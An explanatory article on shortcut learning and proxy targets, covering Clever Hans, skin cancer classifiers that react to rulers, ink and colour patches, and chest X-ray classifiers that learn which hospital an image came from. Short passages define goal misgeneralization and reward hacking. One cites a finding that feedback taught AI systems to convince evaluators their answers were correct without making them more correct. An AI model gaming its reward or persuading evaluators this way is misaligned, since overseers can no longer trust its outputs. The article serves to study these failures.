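# Solving the wrong problem unnoticed: proxy targets and task mismatch in deployed learning systems

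## What it means to solve a different problem

Machine learning systems learn a task from examples or rewards, and their builders mostly test them on more examples of the same kind. A system can do well in both training and testing while tracking something easier than what its builders intended, as long as the two are correlated in the data. In a well-known case, skin cancer classifiers responded to rulers and ink in the photographs. Similar faults have appeared in software that reads hospital scans, in health risk scores and in language models.

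The *intended task* is what the designers wanted the system to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down exactly. Training can't use that intention directly, so it relies on a *training signal*, which can be labels to reproduce, a loss to lower (a number for how far the outputs are from the labels), or a reward to raise. The *proxy target* is what the system learns to track instead of the intended task. The proxy target can match the intended task in almost every case people check, and then nobody notices the difference.

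### Why a good test score is weak evidence

Developers usually check a model by splitting their data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. This *held-out test* catches overfitting, where a model fits its training examples but fails on new ones. It can't catch an accidental regularity in the data, because a random split leaves that regularity in both parts.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on held-out pictures. When the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned to go by position. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: go by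 shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). More held-out testing could not have shown which one the network was using. The training pictures didn't mark shape as the right answer either, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

Telling such rules apart requires different data. An *external test* uses data from another site, time or population. A *stress test* uses inputs chosen or altered to reveal what the model relies on. One training procedure can return many models that score equally well on the held-out test but differ on other data. Researchers call this underlying condition *underspecification*.

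### Clever Hans

The standard comparison is with Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting in Berlin in 1904. Hans seemed to add, multiply, read and know the calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Fraud looked unlikely because von Osten charged no admission and strangers got right answers while he was away. In September, a thirteen-member commission that included a circus manager watched closely for tricks and found none.

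The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans that autumn and published his explanation in German in 1907. The English edition, *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), compares trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. With number cards, Hans tapped correctly 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when he didn't. In tests with large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not.

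Hans was responding to the questioner's posture. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and at the expected tap they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it. Hans started tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when their heads jerked up. Pfungst once asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14 times.

Von Osten had accidentally taught Hans to watch for his movements. The lessons used wooden pins, counting balls and spoken numbers, but in Pfungst's account the only constant element was von Osten's own movement at the final tap. He gave Hans bread and carrots for right answers, as he should have, but Hans could get those answers by watching him as well as by doing arithmetic. The mistakes were misleading too, because when a questioner's attention slipped, Hans was off by one, which looks like a miscount.

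Machine learning researchers have adopted the name. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech data, uses "Clever Hans effect" to mean strong performance that comes from features irrelevant to the task. One of its examples is a set of COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays. Some of them did just as well after Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in the images.

### Where the mismatch gets in

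Hans used a *shortcut*, a cue in the input that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. An image classifier can likewise use grass to identify cows, which fails when a cow is on a beach. In such cases the labels are correct, and the problem comes from the other cues in the input.

In other cases, the problem is the label itself. A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity that developers train on in place of the thing they want, often because that thing is hard to record. Amazon built a tool to pick strong job candidates from résumés and trained it on past human decisions, and the tool favoured men. Removing applicants' names didn't help, since the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Geirhos and colleagues discuss the case as an example of shortcuts, and gender did work as one, but the label was wrong before training began. Past decisions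 record whom people picked, not who would do the job well, so a model that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce any prejudice in them. It would still get a perfect score on a held-out test, or on an external test whose labels record the same decisions.

An agent, a system that acts in an environment and learns from reward, can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game where the only reward came from a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues an unintended goal that matched the intended one during training.

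*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. On such levels, an agent that pursues the proxy optimally already gets the highest reward available, so training does not select against it. This explanation doesn't depend on what the agent wants internally. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a model when its behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well, whether or not the model represents that goal internally.

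This kind of failure is hard to separate clearly from shortcut learning. The right-hand end of the level predicted reward in training much as grass predicts cows, a resemblance that Langosco and colleagues point out. They think the agent's case may be more dangerous, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent can only cause harm by accident.

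*Reward hacking* is closer to the proxy label because the fault is in the reward. A system gets a high reward or score through a flaw in how it is computed, without doing the intended task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) repeats a formal definition from 2022, under which a proxy reward is hackable if one policy scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise separates goals that developers specified imperfectly from goals that a model learned incorrectly from its training data. As an example of imperfect specification, it cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

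### How this differs from being inaccurate

A system with a proxy target may do the wrong task very well, which is a different failure from doing the right task badly, as when a classifier misreads skin lesions. Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in a single agent, which had been rewarded in training for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, with an expert bot alongside to follow. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and could no longer do the task competently. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected so many penalties that it would have scored better by doing nothing.

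The remedies also differ. An inaccurate model often improves with more data of the kind it already has, but more stars in the same two corners would not have reduced the toy network's reliance on position. Size alone doesn't solve the problem either. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that even foundation models, very large models that learn from vast and varied datasets, remain vulnerable to features unrelated to the task.

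### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

*Accuracy*, the share of all cases that a model gets right, doesn't distinguish between missing a sick person and flagging a healthy one. Medical researchers therefore report these mistakes separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick people that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people that it clears.

Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, use data from 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies to evaluate a test based on PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the size of the gland. The test flagged 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It correctly cleared only 263 of the 1,663 men without it, a specificity of 16%. These counts give an accuracy of 35%. Telling every man that he did not have clinically significant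 cancer would have been right 77% of the time but would have missed all 499 cases.

Sensitivity and specificity both change with the cutoff. When researchers raised the PSA density cutoff from 0.08 to 0.15, sensitivity fell to 72% and specificity rose to 57%. The *AUC*, or area under the curve, covers all cutoffs at once. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains that the area under it equals the probability that a random sick person gets a higher score than a random healthy one. A perfect test has an AUC of 1. An AUC of 0.5 means the score doesn't separate the sick from the healthy at all. *%diag_test*, a paper on software for such measures, notes that a test can get this result by answering at random or by giving everybody the same answer.

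The unit being counted also matters. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* illustrates an algorithm with near-perfect sensitivity when measured per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). Counting by lesion shows that the algorithm missed some lesions entirely.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a held-out test contains 1,000 skin images, half malignant and half benign. Rulers appear in 450 of the malignant images and 50 of the benign ones, and the training images have the same proportions. One model has learned the rule "ruler means cancer". It correctly classifies the 450 malignant images with rulers and the 450 benign images without them, for an accuracy of 90%. Another model classifies images by the lesion itself and gets 85% of each group right, so a developer who chooses by test score will pick the model that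 relies on rulers.

Now the developer sends the model to a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have cancer and nobody puts rulers in the pictures. The ruler rule labels every lesion benign. It is right about 900 patients, so it still scores 90%, but it finds none of the cancers. The lesion reader finds 85 of the 100 cancers but also raises 135 false alarms, so it scores 85%. At another clinic with the same patients, the staff put a ruler in every picture, so the ruler rule labels every lesion malignant and scores 10%.

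| Setting | Rule | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, 50% cancers | Ruler | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Held-out test, 50% cancers | Lesion | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Clinic, 10% cancers, no rulers | Ruler | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Clinic, 10% cancers, no rulers | Lesion | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.85 |
| Clinic, 10% cancers, ruler in every image | Ruler | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
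| Clinic, 10% cancers, ruler in every image | Lesion | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.85 |

Staff at the clinic with rulers everywhere would notice something wrong within a day. The failure is harder to detect at the clinic without rulers if staff check only accuracy, because the model does nothing useful there but its accuracy still matches the held-out figure to the percentage point.

Sensitivity reveals the failure immediately, but only when it is measured on the clinic's images. On the held-out test, the ruler rule scores best on every measure in the table. Monaghan and colleagues describe sensitivity and specificity as generally stable when a disease becomes rarer or more common, and this is true of the lesion reader. But that stability depends on the test responding to the disease. The ruler rule responds to photographic habits, so its sensitivity can fall from 90% to zero when those habits change.

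The held-out images contained the evidence. Fifty of the malignant images had no ruler and fifty of the benign ones had one, so a rule that labels images with rulers malignant and the rest benign gets all one hundred wrong. A developer who sorted the results by whether a ruler was present would see this immediately, but only if they thought to check for rulers.

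## Skin cancer classifiers that responded to rulers and ink

### Where the ruler story comes from

The ruler in that example comes from a story about a real classifier. *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) presented a Stanford University network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. The team had close to 130,000 images of skin disease to work with. Esteva told Digital Trends that the network matched board-certified dermatologists at three tasks: recognising keratinocyte carcinomas (the most common human cancers), recognising melanoma (which causes most skin cancer deaths), and recognising melanoma in dermoscopic images (close-ups taken through a lighted magnifier).

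*Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) raised the ruler issue a year later, in reply to two letters about such classifiers, one titled "Automated Dermatological Diagnosis: Hype or Reality?" Three of the five people who signed it had also worked on the 2017 paper. Later accounts credit the group with noticing that rulers were more common in its pictures of malignant lesions, and that the network was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when a ruler was beside it.

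The explanation is plausible because a dermatologist might get out a ruler only for a lesion that already looks like cancer, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2019) explains. Noticing a pattern is weaker evidence than measuring it, though, and the abstract of the 2018 reply gives no figure for how much a ruler changed the network's answers. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out that the Stanford group released neither its training images nor its test images, and didn't try the network on a public benchmark, so outsiders couldn't work out the figure by comparing the network's results on images with and without rulers.

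Some retellings have weakened the story and others have made it much stronger. The *Viewpoint* version names no network and describes something an algorithm "may well" do. Other popular versions say the Stanford network had become a ruler detector. But a network can score a lesion somewhat higher because of a ruler and still depend mostly on the lesion. The network's matching dermatologists doesn't rule out the ruler-detector claim, since the test photographs may have had rulers too, but the retellings offer no evidence for it.

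### Ink on the skin

To measure how a skin marking affects a classifier, researchers need pictures of the same lesion with and without the marking. Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) for *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They then marked the skin with gentian violet, a surgical ink, and photographed the lesions again. They also cropped the marked pictures by hand to remove the ink. The classifier they tested was approved for sale in Europe as a medical device and had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

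| Pictures of the same 130 lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink therefore caused 41 more false alarms. The same moles were assessed with and without ink, so differences between patients can't explain the change. Ink didn't make the classifier miss any melanomas. It flagged all 23 with ink and 22 without it.

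The classifier could have an AUC of 0.922 and a specificity of only 45.8% because specificity depends on the cutoff and AUC doesn't. In an invented example, a mole scores 0.3, a melanoma scores 0.8, and the classifier flags anything at 0.5 or above. If ink raises the scores to 0.6 and 0.9, the mole becomes a false alarm, but the melanoma still scores higher. In the real test, a random inked melanoma scored higher than a random inked mole about 92% of the time. Every picture in that set had ink, so the presence of ink couldn't help the classifier tell them apart, and most of that ranking must have come from the lesion.

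If every picture had ink, a higher cutoff could therefore remove many of the false alarms. In real clinics, though, doctors mark only some lesions. In the invented example, an inked mole at 0.6 would outrank a faint, unmarked melanoma at 0.55. The researchers scored the inked and uninked sets separately, so their AUCs don't show how well the classifier would rank a mixture of the two.

The classifier gave 3 false alarms on the cropped pictures, compared with 17 on the ones that never had ink. Something else near the edges of the ordinary pictures may also have been raising scores. Cropping also makes the lesion a larger part of the image, which could help by itself, and the test doesn't separate these explanations.

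The researchers also made heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. The maps linked the false alarms to the blue markings. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma pictures used for training. This is plausible because surgeons mark lesions they plan to remove, and a later section explains why a model that fits such data as well as possible would use the ink. But changing the test pictures can show that ink raises the score without showing what in the training data caused this.

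The study included only 23 melanomas, so it has little power to detect missed cancers. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity without ink runs from 79% to 99.2%. The evidence for the fall in specificity is much stronger, because the interval with ink (36.7% to 55.2%) lies well below the one without (76.0% to 89.8%).

### Scale bars

*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) came closest to a controlled test of whether rulers affect a classifier's diagnoses. It tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a classifier sold by the German company FotoFinder, on pictures of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. The researchers digitally added scale bars, the small rulers that show a lesion's size, and changed nothing else in the pictures. They used six scale bars from different manufacturers on each picture, which made 910 images including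 the plain ones.

Without a bar, the classifier flagged 87.0% of the melanomas (its sensitivity) and cleared 87.9% of the moles (its specificity). Two of the bars did not significantly change specificity. The other four cut it to between 0% and 43.9%, which raised the number of false alarms from 13 to at least 60. Sensitivity never rose above 95.7% with any bar, so the classifier always missed at least one melanoma, even with the worst bar, when it flagged all 107 moles.

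A classifier's specificity can fall to zero without any change in how it ranks lesions, if all its scores rise together. But two bars also changed the ranking, significantly reducing the AUC from 0.953 to 0.848 in one case and 0.520 in the other. At 0.520, the scores were barely better than chance at separating cancerous lesions from benign ones, even though the lesions were still fully visible.

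This is worse than the ink result, and it doesn't quite fit the idea that the network learned to treat rulers in general as a sign of cancer. A network that had learned that rule should have responded to all six bars, but Moleanalyzer-Pro responded strongly to some designs and hardly at all to others. The designs that drew a strong response may have appeared beside melanomas in its training pictures, so that the network used them as a shortcut. Or they may have been unfamiliar and disrupted the network without ever having been linked to a diagnosis. Adding bars to test pictures can't distinguish these explanations, because the scores would change under either one.

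Ink and scale bars mostly made these classifiers raise more false alarms. Unlike the invented ruler rule, the classifiers still found most melanomas in unmarked images (22 of 23 in the ink study and 20 of 23 in the scale-bar study). The marks are therefore more likely to lead to an unnecessary biopsy than to a missed melanoma. Both studies advise clinics to keep them out of images meant for such a network, although the 2021 paper makes an exception for systems with specific measures to counteract their effect.

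### Coloured patches in a public image collection

Outsiders can check the training data when the images are public, as they are in the widely used archive of skin lesion images run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues downloaded 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the archive. Coloured patches, small charts for calibrating colour, appeared in 8,973 of the benign images and none of the malignant ones, so every lesion in this collection photographed with a patch was benign.

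Nauta and colleagues trained a standard image network on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. The network correctly classified 75.0% of the benign lesions as benign, including 99.9% of those with a patch but only 53.7% of those without one. Sorting the test results by patch would have revealed this gap, but the patches did not cause all of it.

To measure how much the patches themselves mattered, the researchers replaced them with artificial skin using *inpainting*, in which a second network fills a chosen area with plausible pixels. The classifier's specificity on these pictures fell from 99.9% to 78.8%, still far above 53.7%. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may have appeared mainly in pictures of easier, more obviously benign lesions.

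They then tested for the more dangerous error, missed cancers, by copying patches into 361 images of malignant lesions. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%, or from about 320 cancers found to about 69. To check that the patches weren't simply covering something important, the researchers painted artificial skin over the same areas instead, and the large drops disappeared.

The next step was to paint the patches out of the training pictures and train the network again. The retrained network couldn't learn that a patch means "benign", because its training pictures no longer contained any patches.

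| Test pictures | Measure | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All benign images | Specificity | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Benign images without a patch | Specificity | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Benign images with a patch | Specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same images, patch painted out | Specificity | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant images | Sensitivity | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, patch added | Sensitivity | 19.1% | 51.2% |

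The retrained network still classified 99.9% of the benign images with patches as benign. Those lesions may really be easier to classify, or the images may share some other cue, such as coming from the same camera, that painting out the patches wouldn't remove.

The last row shows that adding patches cut the retrained network's sensitivity by about 33 percentage points, although it had never had a chance to learn to associate them with a diagnosis. Nauta and colleagues hadn't expected this, and think the cause may be that patches were now unfamiliar objects. If they are right, the original network's drop of about 70 points doesn't measure the shortcut alone, because any strange object in the picture might have caused some of it. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't isolate the shortcut's effect either, since the patches were familiar to the original network and strange to the retrained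 one. But the comparison shows why measuring the effect of adding an object requires a control, and the scale-bar study had no retrained network to compare with.

The two networks had similar overall results on held-out data, and their scores for individual images were highly correlated (0.96, where 1 is perfect). A developer looking only at those results would have little reason to prefer the network that was safer around patches.

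Covering part of an image is an older way to run this kind of test. According to Nauta and colleagues, Bissoto and colleagues placed black patches over images and showed that skin lesion classifiers relied on the coloured patches. The same method can black out the lesion itself. If a classifier still beats chance, it must be using information from what remains, which could be the surrounding skin, a ruler, or the outline of the blacked-out area if that follows the lesion's shape. A black or grey box also makes the image unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output is hard to interpret. Nauta and colleagues chose inpainting partly to avoid this problem.

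As a check, the researchers also painted artificial skin over random areas of pictures that had no patches. In a small number of cases, this happened to cover ruler markings, and the malignancy score dropped. Rieger and colleagues had earlier reported that rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in the ISIC data. The cases are too few to measure an effect, but they support the claim that classifiers respond to rulers, and other people can examine the pictures. This was a research network, so none of these figures describes a product on sale.

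### Rotated and repeated photographs

Researchers can stress-test a classifier without first suspecting a particular shortcut. Rotating a photograph of a mole doesn't change the diagnosis, so it shouldn't change the classifier's answer. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, built several networks to distinguish melanomas from moles. The networks matched or outperformed dermatologists on standard measures. The researchers then rotated and flipped the test pictures and adjusted their brightness and contrast. These changes led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set.

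The training data had already included rotated and brightened pictures, which developers routinely add to make a model less sensitive to such changes. Young and colleagues were surprised that the networks remained so sensitive. Averaging the predictions over several altered copies of each test picture didn't improve the AUC of their main network.

The median change in score was small, at 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift of that size can reverse the answer only for a lesion close to the cutoff, so many of the reversed answers may have been borderline cases. Those reversals still matter to the patients, but the fault is milder than the one found with the scale bars.

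A more realistic test used multiple photographs of the same lesion, which clinics often take from different angles or at different magnifications. Pictures sent to a Veterans Affairs teledermatology service, where dermatologists assess patients remotely, included 79 lesions with more than one photograph. For 24 of them, the main network flagged at least one picture and cleared another, so the result depended on which photograph it was given.

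These tests show that a network is unstable, but not what it relies on. Rotation isn't a shortcut like ink, because nobody expects melanomas to be photographed at a different angle from moles. A model that uses only the lesion can still fail the rotation test if its predictions change with the lesion's orientation, and a model that relies entirely on rulers can pass because rotating the image leaves the ruler visible.

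Another of their tests addresses more directly which task the network had learned. They showed the main network two conditions absent from its training data, seborrheic keratoses (harmless growths) and actinic keratoses (rough patches from sun damage). Its confidence that these were melanomas was statistically indistinguishable from its confidence on real melanomas. Training had included only melanomas and moles, so "this is a melanoma" and "this isn't a mole" were the same answer for every training picture. The network may have learned something closer to "this isn't a mole", although the result doesn't prove it.

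The confidence scores were also unreliable on familiar conditions. On the Veterans Affairs pictures, the main network's expected accuracy was 90.7%, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%. A doctor who used the scores to decide when to trust the network would have trusted it too often.

### How marketed classifiers do in clinics

In *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025) tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, the commercial classifier from the scale-bar study, in two Australian general practices that focus on skin cancer. Between September 2021 and August 2024, the practices recruited 325 patients with 373 lesions that their doctors suspected were melanoma. The doctors photographed and removed each lesion, and a pathologist then diagnosed it.

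The classifier flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%. It cleared 139 of the 259 other lesions, a specificity of 53.7%. The AUC was 0.615 at one practice and 0.602 at the other. The same product had achieved an AUC of 0.953 on images without a scale bar in the 2021 scale-bar study.

The classifier's answers would have added little to what the doctors already knew. About 31% of the lesions were melanomas, compared with 38% of those the classifier flagged and 23% of those it cleared. A 23% chance of melanoma is too high for a doctor to safely leave a suspicious lesion alone. The classifier's overall accuracy was 56.6%. Calling every lesion benign would have been right 69% of the time but would have missed every melanoma, as with the prostate biopsies.

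Miller and colleagues didn't add or remove any marks, so their results can't show whether the classifier relied on rulers, ink or other cues. The choice of lesions may also explain its poor performance. Doctors with more than ten years' experience had screened out the moles that looked harmless, so the remaining benign lesions were ones that had worried an expert. The melanomas were difficult too, since 85 of the 114 were still confined to the outer layer of the skin and none of the others was more than a millimetre deep. A classifier that judged only the lesions, and did so moderately well, could still do badly on such a collection.

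Location seems to matter as well. Miller and colleagues report that American and European studies of the same device found sensitivities from 81.6% to 97.1% and specificities from 78.8% to 88.9%. Their own earlier Australian study, with 48 lesions, found an accuracy of only 54.2%. They warn that the studies differ too much in size for a direct comparison. The gap could come from the patients, the choice of lesions, the photography or a learned shortcut, and the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to identify the cause. Miller and colleagues conclude that the classifier needs to improve before doctors use it in Australian clinics.

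Results were more favourable for a Swedish program that helps primary care staff decide which suspicious lesions are probably melanoma. EBSCO's *Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Identification* summarises a 2024 study in which the program caught melanomas more often than the staff did, but also raised many more false alarms. The study came from a co-founder of the company behind the program, so an independent repeat would be useful.

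None of these studies reports a patient who was harmed because a classifier used a shortcut. They weren't designed to find such harm, since most of them scored images without anyone acting on the result. Nauta and colleagues warn that patients could miss treatment and possibly die if a clinic used a network like theirs. In the Australian study, the researchers recorded the classifier's score only after the consultation so that it couldn't influence the doctors. The classifier missed 42 melanomas, 8 of them invasive, but the doctors had all 42 removed.

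## Scans tested at other hospitals, and how common the fault is

A classifier can do badly in a new clinic for many reasons, and researchers couldn't distinguish between them using the Australian trial of the skin classifier. They have a better chance of doing so with chest X-rays, because there are large collections from several hospitals and a team can choose which ones to train a network on.

Testing a model at a new site reveals a shortcut when the cue the model relies on no longer predicts the disease there, as happened with rulers in the invented example of the skin clinics.

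### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports external tests on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Either software or human curators extracted the labels from the radiologists' written reports.

| Source | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
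| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% | 46.9 |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% | 63.2 |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% | 49.6 |

They trained one network on the NIH images, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both, then measured the AUC of each on images that were not used to train it.

| Trained on | Held-out test | External tests |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 at Indiana |
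| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH, 0.756 at Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 at Indiana |

The networks trained on scans from one hospital did significantly worse at the other. Their drops at Indiana could have been due to chance, and Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a modest difference. The network trained on scans from both hospitals had by far the best held-out score, but scored 0.116 lower at Indiana.

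That best score, 0.931, was misleading because it came from testing the network on a mix of patients from both hospitals. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on each hospital's patients separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital.

The AUC measures how often a network ranks an image with pneumonia above one without. In the two collections combined, 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others came from the NIH. About 73% of such pairs therefore compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and a network can rank all of those correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated the AUC for a rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It scored 0.861, higher than either network trained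 on a single hospital's images scored on that hospital's patients.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

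A network that can recognise the hospital might not use that information to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether it does, the researchers assembled five new collections, each with 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every collection, exactly 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, held-out test | AUC, Indiana |
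|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, and the network did about as well at Indiana as on the held-out test. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the held-out score rose but the Indiana score did not. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop in performance, because the researchers varied the link between hospital and disease while keeping the hospitals the same.

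The experiment provides much stronger evidence that the shortcut inflated the held-out scores than that it made the networks worse at Indiana. The lowest Indiana score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps with the balanced network's interval of 0.645 to 0.819.

Training and using a network at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and was right for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when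 they looked through the images by hand.

### Other reasons for a lower score

Besides shortcuts, differences in patients and labels could explain the drop between the NIH and Mount Sinai, since either could reduce the accuracy of a network that looked only at the lungs. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Pneumonia may look different in people who are that ill. Mount Sinai's labels also followed a looser standard than those at the other two sites, because its software counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

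A change in the disease rate affects how useful a positive result is, but it doesn't by itself affect the AUC, as long as the sick and healthy patients look the same as before. At Indiana, Zech and colleagues set the cutoff so that the network trained on both hospitals would catch at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. The network flagged 77% of the people without pneumonia, and only 1.3% of the people it flagged had the disease. Any test with such a low specificity would give mostly false alarms where 1% of patients are ill.

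Scores can also fall within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a network to classify COVID-19 on chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the original set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The first set ended in February 2021 and the second continued until January 2022. The patients, the disease or the way staff took the images may have changed in that time, but the two scores aren't enough to identify the cause.

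Scores can even rise at a new site if the test there is easier. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network trained and tested on carelessly labelled images, then tested elsewhere on clear cases that a doctor has picked out.

The size of the drop is also a poor guide to which network to use. The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in the main comparison, but it also had the highest score of the three at Indiana, 0.815. The small number of cases makes that ranking uncertain, but a network could plausibly learn a shortcut and also benefit from seeing more patients. The drop shows how far the held-out score overstated the network's ability, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it would care more about the 0.815.

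### COVID-19 images from separate sources

In 2020, many teams built COVID-19 classifiers using positive images from one collection and negative images from another. This is about the worst possible arrangement, because any consistent difference between the collections predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt classifiers of this kind and examined what the classifiers had learned.

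Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative images from the NIH with 408 images that an online repository had gathered from scientific papers and websites. The researchers meant the second to be more uniform, with 96,270 negative images from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the same regional system. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

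The AUC fell from 0.992 on the held-out test to 0.76 on the other dataset in one direction, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and 60% in the second, even though the hospitals were all in one region.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. They tried simpler networks, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, but the drop was no smaller. The two datasets might also have defined COVID-19 differently, since images in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with clear lungs. The drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. This makes a shortcut more likely, though other differences between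 the patients could still have contributed.

Heat maps of the networks' decisions sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the edges of the image or the markers that show the patient's left and right. A heat map alone is weak evidence that a network relies on the areas it highlights. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component in an image network that focused on the top-left corner, where text often appears, in 62% of 200 COVID-19 X-rays. When they disabled this component in a diagnostic network, 5% of the diagnoses changed, and the rate did not differ significantly between images where the component had focused on the corner and the other images. They argue that other components carry the same information, but the result would be the same if the network detected the text without using it.

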